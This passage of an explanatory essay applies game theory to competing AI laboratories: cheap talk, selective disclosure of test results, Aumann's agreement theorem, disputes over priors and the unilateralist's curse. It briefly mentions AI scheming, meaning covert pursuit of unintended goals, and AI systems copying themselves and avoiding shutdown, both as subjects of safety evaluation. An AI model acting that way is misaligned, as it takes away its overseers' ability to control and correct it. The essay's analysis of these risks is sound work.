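| Both chose Red, without talk | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both chose Red, with talk | 70% | 18.5% |
| Agreements on Red that both players kept | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |

Players announced Red about equally often in the two games but differed in how often they then chose it. In the second game, talk also raised mismatches from 27 to 47 percent of outcomes. Given how the others behaved, the most profitable strategy in that game was to announce Red and choose Blue.

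An AI race resembles the second game, but the problem may be less severe than the poor record of those agreements suggests. In the second game, Red was the better choice only if a player was at least 87.5 percent sure that the partner would choose it too. At a risk of 12 percent, Laboratory A needs to be 81 percent sure that B will pause, but at 20 percent it needs to be only 44 percent sure. After both players in the second game had announced Red, each chose it about half the time. A laboratory with that much trust in its rival would pause at a risk of 20 percent but not at 12. Aumann's argument is therefore most damaging when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

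### Why talk may do more than the theory allows

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that talk leads people to the best outcome and the view that nobody should ever believe it. They think economists have been inconsistent, sometimes assuming one and sometimes the other. They agree that Aumann's argument about the stag hunt has force, but still "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring the hunters together.

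Part of the disagreement is about whether the speaker decides before or after speaking. If A has already decided to build before it speaks, B is right to be suspicious. But if A decides after promising to pause and expects B to believe the promise, A has a reason to keep it, since at a risk of 20 percent A prefers to pause if B does. Clark and colleagues report that Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling in the first case and the matter "rather unclear" in the second. A company that makes a promise while its next model is already in training looks more like the first case.

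In an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and others (1992), almost everyone reached the better outcome when both players announced their intentions. Their game was the one in which Blue always pays 800, so Aumann's argument didn't apply to it, and the result is weaker evidence for talk in general than it is often taken to be. Talk helped much less when only one player could announce, which is a reason for developers to exchange statements rather than wait for one of them to speak for all.

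Honest talk doesn't always lead to the best outcome either. Clark and colleagues tried a third game in which a player choosing Blue earned more if the partner chose Blue too, so nobody had a reason to mislead. Players kept 18 of their 25 agreements on Red, but they announced Red only about half the time and mostly settled on Blue, which was safer and paid 900 each, nearly as much as Red. When the risk is high, racing is a much poorer substitute for a joint pause than Blue was for Red, so laboratories would have less reason to settle for it.

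Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström reached a more hopeful result in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), for a game in which Aumann's condition holds. Two countries each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each very probably prefers that neither does, but there is a small chance that it wants the weapons whatever happens, and neither country knows what the other prefers. Without talk, this small chance can make an arms race certain, through the same sort of chain of fears that kept the two laboratories building at a risk of 15 percent. But if a country is unlikely enough to want the weapons regardless, talk allows an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens.

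In this equilibrium, countries committed to arming pretend to be peaceful. But moderately hawkish countries have a reason to send a tough message. They care less about persuading the other side to disarm than about knowing what it will do, so that it doesn't catch them unarmed. Because these countries identify themselves, a peaceful message is good enough evidence for a peaceful country to refrain from arming.

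Whether this carries over to AI depends on how rare committed builders are. In the two-laboratory race, any developer that puts the risk below 10 percent counts as a committed builder, even if it is sincere and has no special ambition to win. Such developers may be common, because opinions about the risk differ widely. An honest warning may also fail to move them because they already thought the risk was low, rather than because they distrust the rival.

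A listener can also compare several speakers. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan consider a decision maker who consults two fully informed experts, one after the other. Consulting both helps if their biases run in opposite directions, but not if they run in the same direction. Two leading laboratories that both urge a third to slow down are biased the same way, so the second warning may add little to the first. A government might learn more by hearing from a laboratory that wants its rivals restrained and a chip company that wants no restraint. This works only if both know the facts, however, and an outsider can't contradict a laboratory about a test that only the laboratory has seen.

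People are also more honest than the theory predicts. In a 2006 study, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang had students play a version of Sobel and Crawford's game. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less when their bias was larger. But their messages were consistently more informative than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than predicted. Some senders may dislike lying, and others may not think through how a receiver will discount what they say. The first explanation could also apply to executives. The second is less likely to, because companies have lawyers and strategists to help them think this through.

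Even if lying carried a real penalty, the most serious warnings would remain unclear. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses senders who want to appear higher on some scale than they are and who suffer more for bigger lies, for instance through a guilty conscience or the risk of exposure. Senders in the lower part of the scale exaggerate by a predictable amount, so the receiver can work out the truth. But those near the top all make the highest claim available, so the receiver can't tell them apart. Similarly, if every worried laboratory says that its results are extremely alarming, a laboratory with truly exceptional results can't distinguish its warning by making a stronger claim.

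When a developer's words are not credible in themselves, its past conduct may be a better guide. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares the effects of hearing a partner's message and seeing what the partner did in the previous round, in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken. Messages were more effective when the structure of the game made them credible, and seeing past actions was more effective when it didn't. A developer that has delayed a release before, to its own visible disadvantage, may therefore be more persuasive to its rivals than one that has only announced good intentions.

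### Evidence that a laboratory can withhold but not fake

A laboratory might be able to hand over the test itself, with logs that a competent rival could recognize as genuine. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. This changes the problem a great deal, because the receiver can now learn something when the sender discloses nothing.

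Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained in 1981 why others can infer bad news from silence, where "bad" means whatever the silent party would least like them to believe. Suppose a test gives an AI system a danger score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the laboratory wants the government to believe the score is low. If no laboratory published its score, the government would assume 50, so any laboratory with a score below 50 would do better by publishing. The government would realize that the silent ones average 75, so those between 50 and 75 would publish too, and the silent ones would then average 87.5. This continues until only a laboratory with a score of 100 has nothing to gain by publishing.

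A laboratory that wants to slow its rival will publish frightening scores for a system and withhold mild ones, so the rival should take its silence as a sign that the system is safe. In principle, then, nobody needs to order laboratories to share genuine evidence, because the rival learns the score whether or not it is published.

This no longer holds if a laboratory may be silent because it has no evidence, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that a laboratory has run the test. A laboratory that wants to look safe then publishes any score below about 67 and hides anything higher. A quarter of laboratories are silent because they have no score, and another quarter because they are hiding one. The first group averages 50 and the second about 83. The government can't tell them apart, so its best guess for any silent laboratory is about 67. A laboratory with a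 score of 95 can therefore look much safer than it is by staying silent.

If q is the chance that the laboratory has a score, the highest score it will publish, as a fraction of the scale, is

(1 − √(1 − q)) / q.

This is about 0.59 when q is one half and 0.91 when q is 99 percent. So the government learns more from silence if it knows that the laboratory has run the test. It also learns more if it can rule out other innocent reasons for silence. For example, a laboratory might refuse to publish a result because the details would help someone build a weapon. The more often this is true, the easier it is for other laboratories to use it as an excuse.

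The same calculation applies in reverse to a laboratory that wants its rival to slow down. It publishes any score above 33 and hides lower ones. B can believe a published score, but if the laboratory publishes nothing, B's best guess of its score is 33 rather than 0.

An alarming result is weaker evidence when a laboratory has selected it from a larger number of tests. Suppose each test gives an alarming result 15 percent of the time if the system is dangerous and 5 percent of the time if it is safe. B puts the danger at 20 percent, and A shows B one genuine alarming result. If A ran only that test, B should raise its estimate to 43 percent. If A ran ten tests and would have shown B any alarming result it found, B should raise its estimate only to 33 percent, because ten tests on a safe system produce at least one alarm 40 percent of the time. With thirty tests, the estimate should rise only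 to 24 percent. If A shows B the full record of ten tests, with one alarming result and nine mild ones, the estimate should rise to about 22 percent. A has shown B nothing false in any of these cases, but B can't judge the alarming result without knowing how many tests A ran and what the other results were.

### Warning systems in a race

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, applies this kind of reasoning to AI developers. It starts from the observation that a race can make warnings look manipulative. Even good evidence of imminent danger won't lead to joint action if rivals suspect the sender has inflated it.

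In the model, two competing laboratories each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other. The first of two problems is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Both laboratories require too high a level of risk before they will act, because they are afraid of losing their place in the race, so they don't start joint safety work even after a compelling warning. Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

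The two-laboratory race roughly illustrates how such a trap could hold. Suppose each laboratory has a policy of pausing only if the risk exceeds 50 percent, and each knows the other's policy. New tests then convince both that the risk is 40 percent. Both would prefer to pause together, but A knows that B won't pause yet, and A would be 0.60 worse off pausing alone than building. B is in the same position. Neither can gain by lowering its threshold alone, so both keep building even though they believe the warning.

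The second problem is selective disclosure. A laboratory that chooses what to reveal to make a warning sound more severe can undermine its rival's trust in the evidence they share. A rival that has caught a laboratory doing this once has reason to discount its next warning, even if that warning is accurate.

According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it will soon be able to verify the evidence. A laboratory has little to gain by exaggerating a result that its rival will soon check with its own systems. But this favours late warnings over early ones. The laboratory furthest ahead will probably see a new danger first, and while its lead is long, nobody else has a comparable system on which to repeat the test. It could wait to warn its rivals until they have nearly caught up and would more easily believe it, but there would be less time to act.

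Convincing a rival that a warning is true may be less difficult than it seems, because belief matters most between laboratories with nearly equal systems, and these laboratories are best placed to check each other's results. A leader that can remove much of the danger by slowing down on its own has less need to be believed.

The paper also assesses how far current early warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that a laboratory can't gain by misreporting. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and scheming is an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. If laboratories agreed on the scoring before anyone had results, a worried laboratory would be less able to pick whichever measure looked worst. The other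 laboratories would still need to know that it had reported every test.

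## Can developers who disagree about the risk reach agreement by talking?

Suppose Laboratory B hands over the full record of its tests, and Laboratory A's engineers repeat them and get the same results, so neither suspects the other of exaggerating. The two laboratories may still disagree about whether to stop, because A thought the danger was remote before it saw the tests and B thought it was likely. More talk might not help them agree.

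### Why people with the same prior can't agree to disagree

Developers who disagree about the risk would reach agreement by talking if they had started with the same prior. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their current estimates of a probability are common knowledge, the estimates are equal, even if the two have seen completely different evidence. The proof assumes that both revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. If they learn each other's estimates by talking, each also has to trust what the other says, which competitors often can't do.

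To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A's estimate of the danger is 50 percent. Then A's estimate is 50 percent in every situation that remains possible given what the two commonly know, so the danger averaged over all those situations is also 50 percent. If it were also common knowledge that B's estimate was 33 percent, the same average would have to be 33 percent, which is impossible.

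Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe this result when they came across it in 1977. They then studied how people reach agreement. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), they assume that each person could have learned only a finite number of things. If two such people share a prior and take turns stating their estimates, revising them as they listen, they always end up with the same estimate.

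An example from Aumann's paper illustrates the process. Suppose the next AI system is equally likely to be in any of four cases, and each laboratory's tests can only narrow down the cases.

| Case | Is the system dangerous? | Cases A's tests leave open | Cases B's tests leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | No | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | No | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3, 4 | 4 |

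Case 1 is the true one, so A puts the danger at 50 percent and B at 33 percent. A announces 50 percent. B learns nothing, because A would have announced the same number in any of the four cases. B announces 33 percent, which rules out case 4, but A had already ruled it out, so A repeats 50 percent. This time B learns something, because if A's tests had left cases 3 and 4 open, A would now know that it was case 3 and would have said 0 percent. B concludes that it must be case 1 or 2 and moves to 50 percent.

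Aumann used these four cases to show why common knowledge matters. Before anyone speaks, each laboratory can work out the other's estimate, and they still disagree. The estimates aren't common knowledge, because B can't be sure that A knows B's estimate.

A long deadlock doesn't prove that talk has failed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates any number of times and then suddenly agree. In their later paper they proved that any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation, unless one person claims to be certain and the other doesn't immediately agree. So nobody can tell just from what AI leaders have said about the risk over the years that any of them is being unreasonable. The conversation needn't go on indefinitely either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two people with the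 same prior can probably get within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows.

Developers can also agree without pooling their evidence. Suppose two laboratories each test a different component of a system. Each component is equally likely to be type X or type Y, and the system is dangerous only if the types match. After its own test, each laboratory still estimates the risk at 50 percent. They agree immediately, but they would know the answer for certain if they compared results. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, because different evidence usually leads to slightly different estimates, so an exact estimate reveals the evidence behind it. But executives don't give exact estimates, and many different sets of evidence could lead to a range such as "10 to 25 percent."

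A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss the same coin without knowing anything about its bias. Someone who sees one head should estimate a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss, and so should someone who sees three heads and a tail. If the other person says "one third", the right compromise depends on how many tosses each of them has seen. Aumann's theorem still implies that they will agree if they keep exchanging revised estimates, but listing the tosses would be far quicker. Laboratories would also do better to exchange test results than probabilities.

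### Should everyone have the same prior?

The theorem depends on the common prior, and economists have long argued about whether to assume one. The game theorist John Harsanyi held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". He didn't consider this conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic errors, such as disregarding unpleasant information.

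AI developers could easily have such suspicions. B may think that A is ignoring bad news about its own product, and A may think that B's staff have become too fearful after years of reinforcing each other's worries. If so, neither will fully adjust to the other's estimate, even if both started from the same prior.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have different tastes but not that they have different probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both tastes and probabilities separately for each person. On this view, a developer who starts with a 2 percent estimate of the risk and one who starts with 30 percent may disagree without either having made a mistake that the other could point out.

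Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argues that people's beliefs about where their priors came from limit how far those priors can reasonably differ. Suppose developer A's leaders built their careers on software whose faults they could always fix, while developer B's leaders spent theirs reading about how AI might go wrong. If A's leaders think that they would have had B's prior if they had taken the jobs B's leaders took, and that their choice of job had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, they have no good reason to prefer their own prior. Hanson's condition, called pre-rationality, is that people should treat the way they came by their priors like any other evidence. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* also discusses this condition. Hanson proves that people who meet it, and who agree enough about the origins of their priors, must have the same priors.

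Two laboratories could therefore keep different priors only if they also disagreed about whose came from a more reliable source. Hanson requires each to show that its own source was "substantially better at tracking truth". In practice, each will probably find it easy to believe it has met this demanding standard. B will say that its people have thought about the problem the longest, and A will say that its people know how the systems really work. It is also debatable whether rationality requires the condition at all, since people have to use some prior to judge where their priors came from. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right", though worth careful thought.

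### Two laboratories, at 2 and 30 percent

Suppose A initially gives the danger a 2 percent chance of being real, B gives it 30 percent, and neither defers to the other. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so each multiplies its odds by five. A's odds go from 2:98 to 10:98, and B's from 30:70 to 150:70.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
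| Before the evidence | 2% | 30% |
| After one such piece of evidence | 9% | 68% |
| After a second, independent piece | 34% | 91% |

The first piece of evidence widens the gap between A's and B's estimates of the risk from 28 percentage points to 59. The risk threshold is 10 percent with the payoffs of the two-laboratory race, so B would prefer a joint pause, while A would build even if it were certain that B had paused. They have the same evidence and payoffs, and they agree about how strongly the evidence points to danger. Neither has lied or miscalculated, and neither has any more information to share.

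After the second piece of evidence, their estimates are still almost 58 percentage points apart, but both are well above the threshold. The laboratories can want the same thing while disagreeing about the probability, as long as their estimates are on the same side of the threshold. A's estimate nearly crossed it after the first piece of evidence. If that evidence had been six times as likely under danger instead of five, A's estimate would have risen to about 11 percent, which is above the threshold.

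Different priors can prevent agreement, but they don't make every outcome possible. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* makes this point about game theory in general. B's odds are 21 times A's at the start and in every row of the table. If two laboratories read the same test and one becomes more worried while the other becomes less worried, they must disagree about what the test means as well as about the prior.

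If instead the laboratories accepted Hanson's argument and found no reason to prefer either prior, they might both adopt the midpoint, 16 percent. The first piece of evidence would then raise both estimates to about 49 percent. The midpoint is only one of many possible compromises, but it shows how much the estimates depend on the priors.

### Evidence as a means of persuasion

People with different priors have an unusual reason to look for evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik study an adviser and a decision maker who want the same thing but have different priors. The adviser chooses how hard to look for verifiable evidence and then whether to disclose it.

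The earlier example of a safe level of caution, θ, illustrates their results. Suppose A expects θ to be 0 and B expects it to be 2, each with a variance of 1. A chooses its level of caution, and both laboratories suffer a loss equal to the square of the difference between A's choice and θ. B can run a test that gives θ plus an error with a variance of 1. If the test gives y, A would choose y/2 after seeing it, but B would think the right choice is y/2 + 1.

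If nobody runs the test, A chooses 0 and B expects a loss of 5. If B runs the test and shows A the result, B expects a loss of 1.5, so the test is worth 3.5 to B. If B shared A's prior, the test would be worth only 0.5. B values the test seven times as much because it believes A is badly wrong and the result will probably prove it. A expects its opinion after the test to be, on average, the same as it is now.

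But B also has a reason to hide some of what it finds. Suppose A infers nothing from silence and stays at 0. If the test gives −1, which is mildly reassuring, A would lower its caution to −0.5 if it saw the result. Given the same result, B thinks the right level is 0.5, so it prefers to say nothing and leave A at 0. B would withhold every result between −4 and 0 for the same reason. It would publish alarming results, and also extremely reassuring ones, because after those even B would think 0 much too cautious.

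A should therefore suspect that B's silence conceals good news, and choose less caution when B says nothing. This gives B another reason to look for evidence, since A's suspicion hurts B if it has nothing to show. In Che and Kartik's model, a decision maker who can choose from a wide range of advisers does best with one who disagrees somewhat, because the benefit of the adviser's extra effort outweighs the loss from withheld results. The gain depends on the decision maker keeping the decision, because an adviser who gets to decide has nobody to persuade and may not bother to look.

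A company that isn't worried about the risk might learn a great deal from a worried rival's safety research, provided it can tell which tests the rival ran. A worried company might also learn a great deal from a confident rival's research, but it too would need to know which tests the rival ran, because a confident company has a strong incentive to look for evidence that its critics are wrong and an incentive to leave out results that mildly support them.

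### When even unlimited evidence isn't enough

In the table above, evidence eventually moved A past the threshold. With enough evidence, the two laboratories would become practically certain of the same thing, because they know how to read each test. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* that this result can fail if people are even slightly unsure how often each kind of evidence appears when a claim is true and when it is false.

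Suppose the two laboratories test a system so many times that they know it raises an alarm in precisely 30 percent of tests. This would settle the question if they also knew that dangerous systems raise alarms 30 percent of the time and safe ones 10 percent, but nobody has a collection of systems known to be dangerous to compare with. Suppose the most they can say is that a 30 percent alarm rate is five times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one. Then A ends up with a 9 percent probability that the system is dangerous and B with 68 percent, just as if they had seen a single piece of evidence. More tests wouldn't bring them closer, because they already know the alarm rate.

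They may not agree on the factor of five either. A might think that a high alarm rate mostly reflects careful monitoring, and so is twice as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. A's estimate of the risk would then fall to 1 percent while B's rose to 68 percent. The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart likewise argue that perfectly rational people can keep disagreeing, and even disagree more, as their shared evidence grows.

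This doesn't make lasting disagreement inevitable, but it suggests that more tests won't help much unless developers also agree on what the results would mean. They would find that easier before they know which side the results support.

### What happened when people tried

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly specialists, and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records. They spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments, debating and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

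At the beginning, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.1 percent. At the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent.

The researchers found no sign that the participants had failed to engage with or misunderstood each other. The two groups differed little about the next few years, but they disagreed about the longer term and about how the world generally works, including how readily to believe in a danger without precedent. Some of the disagreement was about timing. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median estimate was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. The most useful question that would soon have an answer was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut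 down. But the researchers expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap.

To get from 0.12 percent to 10 percent, a sceptic would need to see evidence about 90 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A worried participant at 20 percent would drop below 10 percent after seeing evidence little more than twice as likely if the danger isn't real as if it is. If developers' estimates are spread out like this, much weaker evidence would persuade a worried developer not to pause than would persuade a sceptical one to pause.

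The institute chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed strongly, so the experiment exaggerates how divided most experts are. AI has also changed enormously since 2023, and some participants may have changed their minds since then. But the participants had time, goodwill and no product to sell, so they were probably in a better position to reach agreement by talking than AI companies would be.

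Other survey evidence leaves more room for persuasion. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, which linked lack of worry to unfamiliarity with AI safety, found that they fell roughly into two groups. One sees AI as a tool people can control, and the other sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who don't know a standard argument may change their minds when they hear it, unlike people who have already spent eight weeks discussing it.

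*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, found that between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. A threshold of 10 percent would therefore split the field almost in half. Two researchers picked at random to run the laboratories in the two-laboratory race would often be on opposite sides of that threshold.

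Company leaders' estimates are harder to compare, since they refer to different events. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent, from October 2023, was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. Hubinger's figure, from September 2026, was for the death of all humans within a decade. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the risk of extinction was "not zero". People who put the risk at 2 percent or at 30 percent could all agree with that and learn nothing from it. Governments have been even vaguer. The 2023 Bletchley Park declaration warned of potentially catastrophic harm without giving a probability.

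### Do developers disagree, or are they trapped?

If opinions differ this much, the developers who race may simply think it is worth the risk. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, described the race as a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think racing is madness. Matthew Barnett replied in a comment under the post that the explanation was "epistemic, not game-theoretic".

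Barnett's argument starts from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner weighs faster economic growth against a one-time risk of extinction. An unsafe system would kill the engineers and investors who built it along with everyone else, so they can't push the harm onto outsiders as a polluting factory does. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach nearly everyone. Someone who gets a fair share of both the harm and the benefit will make roughly the choice that is best for all. If some developers go faster than others would like, they do so because they assign different values to the same risks and benefits.

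Carl Shulman argued that real coordination problems lead even people who believe the risk is large to take more of it. As he describes their reasoning, developers will die no matter whose AI causes the catastrophe, and their rivals are at least as dangerous as they are. Each developer therefore weighs only the small risk it adds against the large gain from being ahead. Its rivals do the same, so the total risk rises, and each developer then judges its next step against that higher level of risk.

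This can happen even if developers agree completely about the risk. Suppose A wins with probability q, and the two laboratories' systems carry risks of rA and rB. A then expects

q(1 − 10rA) + (1 − q)(−1 − 8rB).

If both risks are 5 percent and the race is even, each laboratory has an expected payoff of −0.45. Suppose A can skip a round of tests, raising its chance of winning to 60 percent and the risk of its own system to 8 percent. Its expected payoff improves slightly, to −0.44. But B then skips the same tests, the race is even again, and both expected payoffs fall to −0.72. Skipping another round on the same terms is again barely worthwhile, and once both have done so, the risk is 11 percent and each expected payoff is −0.99. The risk has more than doubled through steps that each looked reasonable, even though both laboratories understood it perfectly.

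Shulman and Barnett disagree mainly about how much of the benefit goes to the winner. If a company gained as much from a rival's safe system as from its own, it would have no reason to skip any tests, and Barnett would be right. Shulman points out that a company a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent, and that some leaders, notably Musk, fear what their rivals would do with great power. Barnett considers Musk unusual and thinks most executives are conventional businesspeople who want profits and market share. But one company gains market share at another's expense, so even conventional businesspeople have some reason to race. Barnett accepts this, but thinks the effect is probably too weak to make the present pace much faster than would be best for everyone. Their remaining disagreement is more about the size of the effect than about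 whether it exists.

Shulman thinks that, if they had no competitors, most company leaders who expect to build extremely capable AI would like a year or two for safety testing when they get close. They wouldn't want an indefinite ban, because they think the benefits are worth the risk. Disagreement about the risk also makes the trap worse, because the least worried developer raises the baseline risk for the others.

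Barnett proposed a way to test whether AI companies want everyone to slow down and continue only because the others do. If so, they should be lobbying for international limits while moving as fast as possible themselves. In May 2025 Barnett knew of no such lobbying. The test is reasonable but not decisive, because a company might keep quiet if it thought lobbying was hopeless, and a company that did call for limits might want them mainly for its rivals. Grace asked why company leaders haven't just agreed to pause, and Barnett's account would give the simple answer that perhaps, on balance, they don't want to.

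A developer's response to a change in the competition, with the evidence about risk unchanged, would be more revealing. If a company suddenly gains a long lead and uses it to test more carefully, it was probably racing because of its rivals. If it continues at the same speed, it probably thinks the risk is acceptable. Written policies can show some of this. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. A company concerned only with its own estimate of the danger would have little use for such a clause, so this is some evidence for Shulman's account. Developers' private risk estimates would also help. A developer that builds while putting the risk at 2 percent fits Barnett's account, while one that builds at 20 percent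 but would stop if the others did fits Shulman's.

### Agreeing on what would change their minds

Developers who can't agree on how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on what to do if certain evidence appears. Mengesha proposes that laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies file such plans in a public registry, listing the events that would trigger action and what each organization would do.

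For laboratories A and B, at 2 and 30 percent, the obvious trigger is two pieces of evidence, since both laboratories would then be above the threshold. Suppose each piece is an alarming test result, which a dangerous system would produce 80 percent of the time and a safe one 16 percent. B thinks there is a 21 percent chance that both tests will raise an alarm, while A thinks the chance is under 4 percent. A would therefore expect to give up little by promising to pause after two alarms, and B would value the promise. Their disagreement makes the bargain easier to reach, because each expects the tests to support its own view.

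A may find the promise easy to make but be reluctant to keep it once the alarms have gone off. With its estimate of the risk at 34 percent, though, A would prefer to pause as long as it was at least 22 percent confident that B would too. Choosing the tests is harder, because A has to accept in advance that two alarms would multiply its odds of disaster by 25. It won't accept that if it thinks alarms are mostly a sign of careful monitoring.

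## What happens when each developer acts on its own estimate?

Developers that can't agree in advance on what would make them stop will each rely on their own estimate of the danger. This need not end badly, because a group of imperfect judges can be more accurate than any one of them.

The best-known result of this kind is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose three judges each have a 70 percent chance of correctly deciding whether an AI system is safe, and they decide by majority vote. The group is right 78 percent of the time, because all three judges are right 34 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44 percent of the time. A group of eleven such judges would be right 92 percent of the time, and the probability approaches 100 percent as more judges join.

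The theorem applies only to judges who are right more often than not. If three judges are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority vote is right only 35 percent of the time. The judges must also make independent errors, want the same thing, and vote for what they privately believe. Finally, the theorem requires a vote, and AI developers don't poll their rivals before releasing a system.

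### The most optimistic laboratory decides

Suppose five laboratories could each build the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. All five would judge it correctly only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At least one would build it the other 67 percent of the time. A majority vote among the five would approve it only 6 percent of the time.

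Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the one that most overestimates its value tends to take it. If each has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one of N actors takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

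With ten laboratories instead of five, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 67 to 89 percent. No laboratory in this example is selfish or biased towards optimism. The average of the five estimates may be very accurate, but whether anyone goes ahead depends only on the highest one.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. With more bidders, the highest estimate is likely to be further above the item's true value.

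The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be a real case of someone acting on his own estimate. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. Other scientists may have made the same choice. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which prompted Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

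### When everyone makes the same mistake

AI laboratories use many of the same tests and training methods, and researchers move between laboratories, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The table shows how much this matters for the five laboratories. The middle column assumes that they all rely on one shared judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. The last column assumes that errors are independent and that each laboratory has a 20 percent chance of judging a safe system dangerous.

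| Who can approve the system | Dangerous system goes ahead: independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared | Safe system gets blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory | 67% | 44% | 20% | 0.03% |
| A majority | 6% | 13% | 20% | 6% |
| All five together | 0.03% | 10% | 20% | 67% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, because five laboratories with the same blind spot are no more likely to go wrong than one. But shared errors also remove the protection of voting. If all five laboratories trust a test that misses a danger, a unanimous panel will approve the system as readily as a single company would. Developers who worry about the curse therefore need to use different tests as well as consult each other.

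The bottom right figure shows the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. When a step needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic member can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A panel of laboratories with the same rule might block a system that would have found new medicines. A pause that works only if every laboratory joins has the same weakness, because the laboratory that thinks least of it can make it fail by staying out.

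### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people in such situations should be less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to follow this principle.

Actors could share their data and reasoning before they decide, which is the obvious remedy, but this takes time and may not produce agreement. Forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks still disagreed. Some information is also too dangerous to share. For example, laboratories can't safely circulate the recipe for a weapon to discuss whether to publish it.

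An actor who can't consult the others could still allow for the curse. Its decision to go ahead makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against the step, so it should judge the step as if they had. Careful bidders lower their bids for the same reason. In the paper's example, a step is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and the typical error in judging its value is as large as the typical value itself. A sole actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate of 0.54, and with four, each should require 1. These thresholds are a joint plan of the kind a team would choose. The actors can follow it without communicating, but each has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to be equally strict.

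Finally, actors could keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the laboratory with the tallest chief executive decide, reduces the chance that a dangerous system goes ahead from 67 percent to 20 percent. A majority vote reduces it further and is easier to defend. Microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombined DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

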